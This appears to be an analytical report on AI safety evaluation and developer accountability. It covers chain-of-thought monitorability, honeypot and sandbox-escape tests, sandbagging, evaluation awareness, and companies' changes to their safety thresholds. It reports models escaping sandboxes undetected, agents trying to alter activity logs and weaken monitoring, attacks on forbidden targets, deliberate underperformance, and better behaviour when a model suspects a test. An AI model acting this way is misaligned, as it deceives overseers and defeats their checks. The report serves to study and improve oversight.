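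Avoiding such penalties isn't enough to keep the reasoning informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Models with a lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. These are all standard ways to make models more capable, so the researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. This finding gives developers another reason to track training loss, which may help predict when they can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning.

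AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous record was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't know how often models leave content out without being told.

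In another test, AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

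The models in these cases were instructed, so the results show what they can do rather than what they are inclined to do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's measurements that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Attempts that models make without instruction have so far been easier to catch. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken monitoring, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning was transparent in those cases and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning.

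### How to read a zero

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a clean test result can hide. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been working on, and surrounded them with honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model has no permission to touch. The models had to exploit a given flaw in each task. Some tasks were extremely difficult or impossible, but a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. With the safeguards set only to observe, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

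Chance is easy to rule out as an explanation for the difference. If Astra also attacked 56% of the time, it would have had only a 0.03% chance of making no attempt in ten tests. Showing that its rate is close to zero takes more tests, since a model that attacked 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of making no attempt in 30. Several other explanations remain.

| Why Astra made no attempts | Evidence that would support this explanation |
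|---|---|
| It is generally less inclined to attack forbidden targets | It also behaves well in unfamiliar tests and in records of real use |
| It recognised the honeypots | It misbehaves more when researchers damp its internal signs of suspicion, or use tests that it rarely recognises |
| It had learned to avoid this particular kind of target | It behaves well around similar targets but gives in to different temptations |
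| It could solve the tasks honestly, so it had less need to cheat | It makes attempts once researchers include only impossible tasks |
| It cheated in a way that the test did not count | Experts find other shortcuts in the full records |

OpenAI's own evidence weakens the explanation that Astra had less need to cheat. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, but the test was deliberately hard enough to leave it stuck on others. OpenAI also tested what the model did during office work after an automatic reviewer rejected an action it had tried to take. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer, which suggests that its restraint extends beyond hacking tasks.

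In AISI's simulations, however, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors. This is hard to explain if Astra is generally reluctant to attack, but easy to explain if its training taught it to respect explicit restrictions and didn't cover other situations. OpenAI had concentrated on restrictions and authorised scope in Astra's alignment training. The improvement is probably real, but narrower than a fall from 56% to zero suggests.

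Running more honeypot tests helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 95% of honeypots and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks in 56% of the rest. It then attacks in 0.05 × 0.56, or 2.8%, of tests. It would get through 20 tests without attacking 57% of the time, and through 100 tests 6% of the time. A hundred clean results would therefore be fairly good evidence against this kind of model. But a model that recognised every honeypot would pass any number of tests, and the only way to learn more would then be to make the tests harder to recognise.

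The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's models. Those that followed Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer needs more than a clean test to continue safely. The developer should also be able to show that training didn't reward the model for subverting it, that the model never attempted subversion during internal use, and that the developer would have detected any reasoning about subversion. By that standard, OpenAI's two tests would contribute to one part of the case for Astra.

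### How common spontaneous sandbagging is

Spontaneous sandbagging on ability tests is probably rare. In most demonstrations, researchers gave the model an instruction, special training or a document explaining why a low score would benefit it. Scores on dangerous-capability tests have also kept rising. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and exceeded three of OpenAI's four biology thresholds once the company allowed for refusals, results that would be surprising from a model trying to avoid restrictions. Hsu and Arnesen found that models did worse in safety tests than in real use, which also contradicts the idea that models routinely fake good conduct when tested.

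Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. But it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also declines to guarantee in its safety framework that it will meet its recommended standard for misaligned systems, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

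The sceptics are probably right about the models so far. Ordinary mistakes, such as setting too small a token budget, are much better documented as a cause of low scores than deliberate failure is. However, nobody can count the cases that testers missed, and the main way to catch a model failing on purpose has been to read its reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable. High scores in hacking are also weak evidence that a model isn't holding back in a different field. And the sceptical case applies mainly to tests of ability. Evidence from Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 suggests that models already behave better when they suspect their conduct is being tested, without anyone asking them to.

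### What testers can do, and where it stops working

Further training is the most promising way to recover hidden ability. The evidence includes AISI's exercise and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover abilities they had trained models to hide. To check whether the training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one, the water company could give an older, trusted model the same training. If the trusted model improves from 12 exercises to 14 and the new one from 12 to 31, most of the new model's gain probably came from ability it already had.

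This method needs correct demonstrations. The company can write some for a simulated utility, but the highest thresholds describe attacks that no expert knows how to carry out, so nobody can demonstrate them. Testers can still reward the model's best attempts, but this doesn't work if the model never makes a serious one. Researchers had also taught the models in both studies to hide their ability, so a model that developed the habit by itself might respond differently.

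Researchers can also look for suspicion or withheld knowledge in a model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Anthropic used such methods to produce its 43% figure and in its experiment on Sonnet 4.5. But researchers have to check that an internal signal means what they think it means. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this requires data from real deployment. A detector that can tell one artificial test from another may not recognise how a model thinks when the stakes are real. Training a model until the detector stops flagging it might also teach the model to hide the internal signal, much as the model in OpenAI's experiment learned to hide its intent.

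More realistic tests give the model less reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts with real conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening and lets the new model continue from there. This works well for common faults, but detecting rare ones takes a lot of data. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, replaying 50,000 has only a 39% chance of showing the misbehaviour at all. The method also can't reproduce an opportunity that no earlier model had, such as control of a real utility.

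Models in real use also sometimes suspect that they are being tested. In a discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter explained that models mentioned tests less in simulated conversations without tools than in real deployment, probably because real tools produce errors and other surprises. A test should therefore arouse as much suspicion as real use does, since a model that is unusually trusting in the test may also behave unusually. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

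When none of this settles the question, OpenAI plans to fall back on a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Its framework doesn't explain how to calculate one, but a simple version would be

highest plausible score = observed score / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the largest share of the exercises it could solve that the model might be failing on purpose. The water company's model solved 12 of 40 exercises, or 30%. If *s* is 20%, its real ability could be as high as 38%, which is below the alert threshold of 50%. If *s* is 40%, it reaches the threshold. So the company doesn't have to prove that its model never sandbags. It has to show that the model fails fewer than four in ten of the exercises it could solve.

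The company could estimate *s* from the gain after further training, or from how the model does on similar repairs for customers, where it has less reason to fail. Without such evidence, *s* could be almost anything, and a cautious company would have to assume that every capable model has crossed the threshold. That assumption protects the public against a hidden ability but, like OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology, it keeps the alert on for every new model.

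The equivalent rule for conduct would be to plan for the worst rate that testers observed under any realistic condition. A company assessing Fable 5.2 on peralice's task would assume 34% or more and ignore the 7%. OpenAI would choose safeguards for Astra as if the model might still behave like GPT-5.6 Sol. It did part of this by releasing Astra with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, despite the clean honeypot results.

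## When the developer shapes its own indicators

A model can lower its own score only if it recognises the test, but the company running the test chooses the model, the date, the computing budget and the wording of the result. Suppose the water company's new model would solve 24 of the 40 exercises in a thorough test, above the alert threshold of 20. The company could avoid an alert in six ways.

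| Choice | What the water company could do |
|---|---|
| Which version to test | Test a copy from before the last month of training, which solves 19 |
| When to test | Call the model a minor update and wait for the next scheduled test |
| How hard to push the model | Allow a tenth of the tokens that an attacker could afford |
| Which result to report | Run the test five times and report the lowest score |
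| How to read the wording | Decide that exercises solved by an unexpected shortcut don't count |
| Whether to keep the threshold | Raise it to 26 |

Most of these decisions can also be honest. The last month of training may have changed only the model's tone, and the shortcut may be a real flaw in the exercise. A low reading is therefore not evidence that anyone wanted one. In most known cases, the public record shows what a company did but not why.

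### The version and the date

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had six months to assess GPT-4 two years earlier, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The article also reported a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster, that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it launched.

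Automation can cut the time a benchmark takes from weeks to hours, but it helps less with abilities that experts find only by exploring a model for months. OpenAI's claim about versions would be easier to check, because a company can repeat a sample of its tests on the released model and publish both scores.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

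In April 2025 an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick placed second on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general quality. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. Meta had labelled the first version as experimental, so it had not hidden the difference. No equally clear mismatch between versions is known for a dangerous-capability test.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, having used the time to improve its elicitation. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 2% in three days. Anthropic then lengthened the limit to six months, and at the same rate ability grows by 68% in the three extra months. The longer limit therefore mattered far more than the missed deadline, although Anthropic had good reasons for the change and still required new tests after a fourfold increase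 in effective compute.

Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discusses any significantly more capable model upon release, but it decides which models are "significantly more capable".

### The effort behind a score

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed a problem with its safety buffer, along with the missing elicitation techniques. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because the company tested after every fourfold increase, this left a margin of 6 / 4, or 1.5. In one domain, however, Anthropic had not designed its tests to demonstrate the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observed trends and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal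 because abilities were still improving smoothly.

Anthropic had admitted that it could not demonstrate the sixfold buffer in its old policy. The new policy removed the buffer, and with it the number that had made this failure visible. It also replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort that Anthropic expected from real attackers. The new requirement reflects the actual danger better, because an attacker's budget has nothing to do with what a model cost to train. But an auditor could have checked the 1% from the company's records, and can only judge whether a test matches an attacker's effort by forming an opinion about attackers.

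The Financial Times article included a similar complaint about OpenAI, that the company had committed to fine-tuning special versions of its models to find out how dangerous they could become if misused, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. OpenAI answered that the field has no agreed method for such tests and that its own approach was the best available. Four days later it published its current *Preparedness Framework*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new text no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned versions, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

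### Which result to publish

Models work partly at random, so the same model gets different scores in repeated runs of one test. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of five runs is then, on average,

1.16 × 5 ≈ 6 points

below the true score. For a model whose true score is 53%, just above an alert threshold of 50%, the choice of result decides whether the alert goes off.

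| What the company reports | Chance of a score below 50% |
|---|---|
| A single run | 27% |
| The lowest of five runs | 80% |
| The average of five runs | 9% |

This can happen without anyone hiding results. An engineer who sees a surprisingly high score may suspect a fault and rerun the test, but accept a low score without question. If the engineer allows up to five runs and stops at the first score under 50%, the chance of ending below the threshold is again 80%. A company can prevent this by setting the number of runs beforehand and reporting the average score.

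*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, measures selective reporting in a setting where companies want high scores. Chatbot Arena let some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the results they chose. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart, with several other models ranked between them. If a developer entered 27 equally good versions, the number Meta tried before releasing Llama 4, the best score would, on average, be about two standard deviations too high.

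Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the same ranking. The organisation behind Chatbot Arena disputed parts of their analysis and replied that any developer could test models before release. Neither point affects the experiment with identical copies. The study is good evidence that developers pick favourable results when the rules allow it, but it did not measure how often they do so on safety tests. No developer is known to have reported the lowest of several runs on a test of dangerous abilities, but companies seldom publish every run, so outsiders would have trouble finding such a case.

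The best documented case in safety reporting concerns how a company described its uncertainty. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR, which reviewed the report, also read a private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

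METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is right, because nobody can measure a speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but suggested a gap from the threshold that the evidence did not support.

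METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

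Anthropic also decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected METR's findings, and it used that right. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge it.

### How a company reads its own words

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the text by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and would try to clarify the wording in the next update. The same two people decided whether a model could go on sale.

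An ambiguity in Anthropic's first policy had already come up in 2024. The policy contained placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work by itself, and Anthropic replaced them without a formal amendment. Anthropic later disclosed that the policy could be read as requiring one. By its account, the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability, so the replacement probably did not make an alert less likely.

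In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models because holding them back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a written case that the model was below the threshold. This is a real constraint, because colleagues can criticise a written argument. But the chief executive could still approve a weak case, which would have the same result as ignoring a strong warning.

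Anthropic also made a less noticeable change to how it handles unclear evidence. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold for automated research counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In August 2026, Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. That doubt would probably have been enough to set off the trigger under the earlier rule.

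By early November, people were interpreting the same threshold differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential evidence. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, four days after Cotra's article, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold.

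Zinner points out that the declaration was about where research is heading, so it does not contradict Anthropic's assessment, published the day before, that its newest model was below the threshold. But because the wording covers forecasts, it was also possible to argue that the right date was July, November or some time in between.

### Changing the text

When a company changes its threshold publicly, readers can at least compare the versions. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its safety framework, and several of its changes affect when an alert goes off or what happens afterwards.

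On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet. The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new one also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal the model's weights. Anthropic defined them as employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

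Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because a company can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall published weights. The dates alone do not show whether Opus 4 would have failed the older standard.

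The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, and stopped listing cyber operations as a danger under assessment. It also removed the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, which had required a written case on misalignment risks. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes that the company no longer commits to writing this case, though its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

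In May 2026 Anthropic revised its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The table gives the last three wordings in shortened form.

| In force from | Whom the model helps | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Raise a team of beginning PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme | None given |
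| February 2026 | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Significantly help" them make and use a weapon | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Take the place of a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the May 2026 change as a clarification, but it changed which models would cross the threshold. A model that halves the time an expert team needs, but cannot replace its leading specialist, might cross only the February threshold. A model that replaces the specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the May threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the revision made an alert more or less likely, and an outsider could find out only if Anthropic judged the same model against both texts.

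Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research even more often. In 2025, the threshold was effective compute growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35², or roughly a thousandfold. In February 2026, it became a model that could compress two years of progress from that period into one. Since July, Anthropic has compared the present pace with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. Using the fastest period instead of an average one makes the threshold harder to reach.

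The July revision also settled how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other sources of progress dry up. Suppose capability on some index used to rise by 17 points a year, and would now rise by 10 with people alone but rises by 30 with AI. AI has tripled the pace people would manage alone, but 30 is only 1.8 times the old rate, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue steadily without accelerating further, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic later declared that it had met the threshold, which is evidence against the suspicion that it rewrote the text to avoid ever reaching it.

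Google has the option to raise an alert threshold that a model has just reached, but no public case of it doing so is known. The closest case is from 2025, when Google changed its method. After that change, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below a weapons alert threshold that an older model had reached.

Raising an alert threshold uses up part of the safety buffer. In the earlier example, ability doubled every four months, and tests came every six months and revealed half of a model's ability, so the threshold had to be 18% of the danger level. If the company raised it to 30%, a model testing just under the threshold would have an actual ability of 60% of the danger level, and six months later its successor would be at 1.7 times the danger level. The higher threshold would be safe only if the company also tested every three months or got better at drawing out the model's ability.

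### Clauses on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all left themselves some freedom to do less if competitors are less careful. The table covers Anthropic's policies since 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025.

| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult government authorities and present the case publicly as far as possible |
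| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its own share being small | Go ahead | Analyse competitors in the Risk Report; if the argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
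| OpenAI | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, say so publicly, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide whether to adopt some of its own measures | None listed |

The argument behind these clauses is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what others already cause. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest because it must remain safer than the rival it points to. No company is known to have publicly used any of these clauses. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

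Marginal reasoning can fail even if every company applies it honestly. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and any one of these models without safeguards is enough for an attack. Once two companies have dropped their safeguards, the third adds no risk by dropping its own. Each company can then truthfully say that it adds no risk, because an attacker could use either of the other two models. The overall danger is real, but no company's share of it is large enough to set off a trigger. Anthropic's requirement to acknowledge high absolute risk makes this problem visible but doesn't prevent it.

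The 2026 policy also has clauses that call for more caution. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will match their protection, delaying if necessary. If only one of them introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

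### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company that passed a test while defeating its purpose. Its diesel cars had software to detect emissions tests. In 2013 and 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two of its models on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

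Like AI developers, Volkswagen knew the test in advance and could prepare for it. But Volkswagen broke a legal limit set by someone else and lied about it, and prosecutors proved that it did so deliberately. AI developers mostly write their own limits, and Anthropic disclosed its lapses and changes itself. There is no comparable evidence of deliberate deception in a safety test at an AI company. Outsiders could also obtain a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but they can't borrow an unreleased model, and no instrument measures dangerous ability directly.

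Ordinary fuel tests in Europe are a closer parallel to what AI developers can do. The rules gave carmakers considerable freedom in how they prepared a car, including its tyres and the condition of its battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia tests, found that real fuel consumption was about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015. Much of that gap came from small, legal choices by manufacturers. A developer could produce a similar gap without breaking any rule by testing a slightly older version of its model with a slightly low token budget.

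### The developers' case

Developers have serious arguments for keeping this discretion, and Anthropic has set them out most fully. Its first argument is that fixed thresholds were harder to use than expected. Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not establish with the available testing methods whether they had passed them. Its first policy also contained mistakes that needed correcting. For example, by 2024 Anthropic had concluded that the level it had chosen for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help did not call for the stronger safeguards, so it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing.

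Some of the promised responses may also be impossible for one company to carry out alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. Instead, it changed the policy openly, arguing that easy definitions would have defeated the policy's purpose.

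Stopping alone may not reduce the total danger either. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use AI. Forty use a careful company's model, which gives each a 1% chance of success, and 60 use a careless rival's, which gives each 3%. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. If the careful company withdraws its model and all 40 switch to the rival, the number rises to 3.0. If only ten switch and the rest give up, it falls to 2.1. In general, withdrawal makes things worse when

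share of attackers who switch > careful company's risk per attacker / rival's risk per attacker,

which here is one third. The careful company would also lose revenue for safety research and some of its influence over the rest of the industry.

A trigger with very burdensome requirements also gives a company a reason not to admit it has reached it. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. If an admission leads to reports and extra protection instead of an indefinite halt, staff can be franker about the evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious research threshold under the lighter policy. This fits the argument, but one case can't establish that the lighter policy was the reason.

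Developers can also point out that their triggers have fired and placed burdens on them. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and restricted what customers could do with it. Anthropic says its policy made it build better filters and that the cost of the stronger protections is reasonable for the company.

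The old promise was never unconditional either. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said specifically that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

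### The critics' answers

Mowshowitz replies that the purpose of the old safety levels was to constrain Anthropic. If a promised safeguard later proved expensive, the company would have had to build it or admit that it had not. The new policy relies on "strong arguments", and Anthropic itself decides whether they are strong. Mowshowitz's main objection is that nothing in the policy blocks a release, and he doubts that the arrangement would be acceptable if every other developer also judged its own arguments.

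He also finds that the clauses on rivals cover the case where Anthropic has a clear lead and the case where its competitors are careful, but not the case he considers most likely, where strong competitors have worse safeguards and no one clearly leads. He writes that Anthropic would presumably go ahead in that case.

The argument against stopping alone depends on how many attackers would switch to another company's model, which nobody has measured. It is strong when several companies already sell the ability in question. But if a model can do something no rival's model can, attackers have no alternative, so withdrawing it clearly reduces the risk for a time. Triggers are meant mainly for such models. Anthropic concedes that stopping alone can help in this case by promising to delay when it has the lead, but the promise applies only to highly capable models and only if the company has clear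 evidence of its lead.

GovAI adds that a company that paused, and so stopped selling its best product, would show governments and rivals that it took the danger seriously. A company that published a finding of unacceptable risk but released the model anyway would probably attract less attention. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should also press harder for regulation than it has. GovAI still came to see the rewrite fairly favourably, because it had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. It remains worried that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

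The slowdowns so far have lasted weeks, and the companies could end them by adding to safeguards they had already begun to build. They are good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay when it can finish the safeguards soon, but they don't show that it would accept a long one. No developer has yet faced a trigger whose safeguards would take a year to build while rivals kept selling, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause before facing one.

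The developers' best argument for the changes is that dangerous abilities are hard to measure. That is a good reason to replace outdated tests and correct misplaced thresholds, but not to require a positive finding where doubt used to be enough, because the harder an ability is to measure, the longer a company can go without making such a finding.

Developers could stay free to correct mistakes while making it harder to change an indicator for convenience. They could apply each new wording only to models whose training starts afterwards, and judge the current model against both the old and new wording. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 under the older wording on insiders, or explain why it could not.

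## Combining indicators and having outsiders check them

A company that can lower one indicator may be unable to lower several different ones at once, especially if people outside its control measure some of them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the readings and on whether one trick can defeat them all.

### Any, most or a weighted judgement

Suppose the water company uses three indicators. Each one misses 20% of the models that have crossed the capability threshold and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that haven't. If the errors are independent, the results are:

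| Rule for raising the alert | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any indicator fires | 0.8% | 14% |
| At least two fire | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three fire | 49% | 0.01% |

The "any" rule misses a crossing only if all three indicators miss it (0.2³), but it gives a false alarm if any one of them does (1 − 0.95³).

A weighted judgement treats each reading as evidence. An indicator is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16 times, as likely to fire if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, and 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21 times, as likely to stay quiet. If the company initially puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 10%, one alarm from three indicators lowers it to 7%, while two alarms raise it to 86%. The company's costs determine how many alarms it needs before acting. In the earlier example, safeguards were worthwhile above a probability of 2%, so one alarm is enough. If they were worthwhile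 only above 50%, the company would need two.

Weights can also reflect that some indicators are better than others, but someone has to choose the weights, and an executive who wants to launch can give less weight to whichever indicator fired.

METR's study of research pace at Anthropic shows why judgement is sometimes unavoidable. METR looked at benchmark results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the benchmarks alone implied a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. In informal polls, according to Brinsa, staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised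 them. The staff polls would have triggered an "any indicator above two" rule, even though they measure something different from the pace of progress. The result of a majority rule would have depended on how many of the benchmark analyses were counted separately.

The "any" rule is the hardest to defeat. If suppressing the three indicators costs $1 million, $2 million and $10 million, a strategist has to spend $13 million to avoid an alert under the "any" rule but only $3 million if an alert requires two indicators. The company can limit the disruption from false alarms by responding in steps, so that one alarm leads to closer testing and two delay the release.

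### Shared weaknesses

The miss rates no longer hold if one strategy defeats all three indicators. For example, three hacking tests might all use the same low token budget, or a model might recognise all three as tests. The "any" rule then misses 20% of crossings, the same as one indicator alone. It may still have a 14% false-alarm rate, because false alarms can have separate causes.

The indicators are more likely to share some weaknesses but not all. Suppose a shared weakness makes all three miss the same 10% of crossings, and separate faults cause the rest of each one's misses.

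| Indicators under the "any" rule | Crossings missed |
|---|---|
| The original three | 10.1% |
| A fourth with the same weakness | 10.0% |
| A fourth without that weakness, missing 20% | 2.0% |
| A fourth without that weakness, missing 50% | 5.1% |

Adding a poor indicator of a different kind is therefore more useful than adding another good one of the same kind. Two indicators are of the same kind, in this sense, if the same person could lower both readings using the same method.

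### Grading the indicators

The grades below rate how hard it is to keep an indicator's reading low when the danger is real. They are judgements based on the evidence about each indicator.

| Indicator | Who could distort it, and how | Cost of doing so | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developer, through weak elicitation; model, by failing on purpose | Low for the developer; uncertain for the model | Weak if the developer runs them, fair if outsiders do |
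| Training compute | Developer, through distillation or more efficient methods | Low and legal; falsifying records is riskier | Fair |
| Training loss | Developer, by spoiling predictions or relying more on reinforcement learning | Very low if it knows the test text, higher if outsiders choose the text later | Weak to fair |
| Research pace | Developer, by choosing the baseline or the measure | Very low | Weak |
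| Usage | Users, by disguising requests; developer, by monitoring less | Low for skilled users; monitoring less saves the developer money | Fair |
| Incidents | Developer, by not reporting them | Low for internal incidents, high once outsiders are harmed | Strong, but late |

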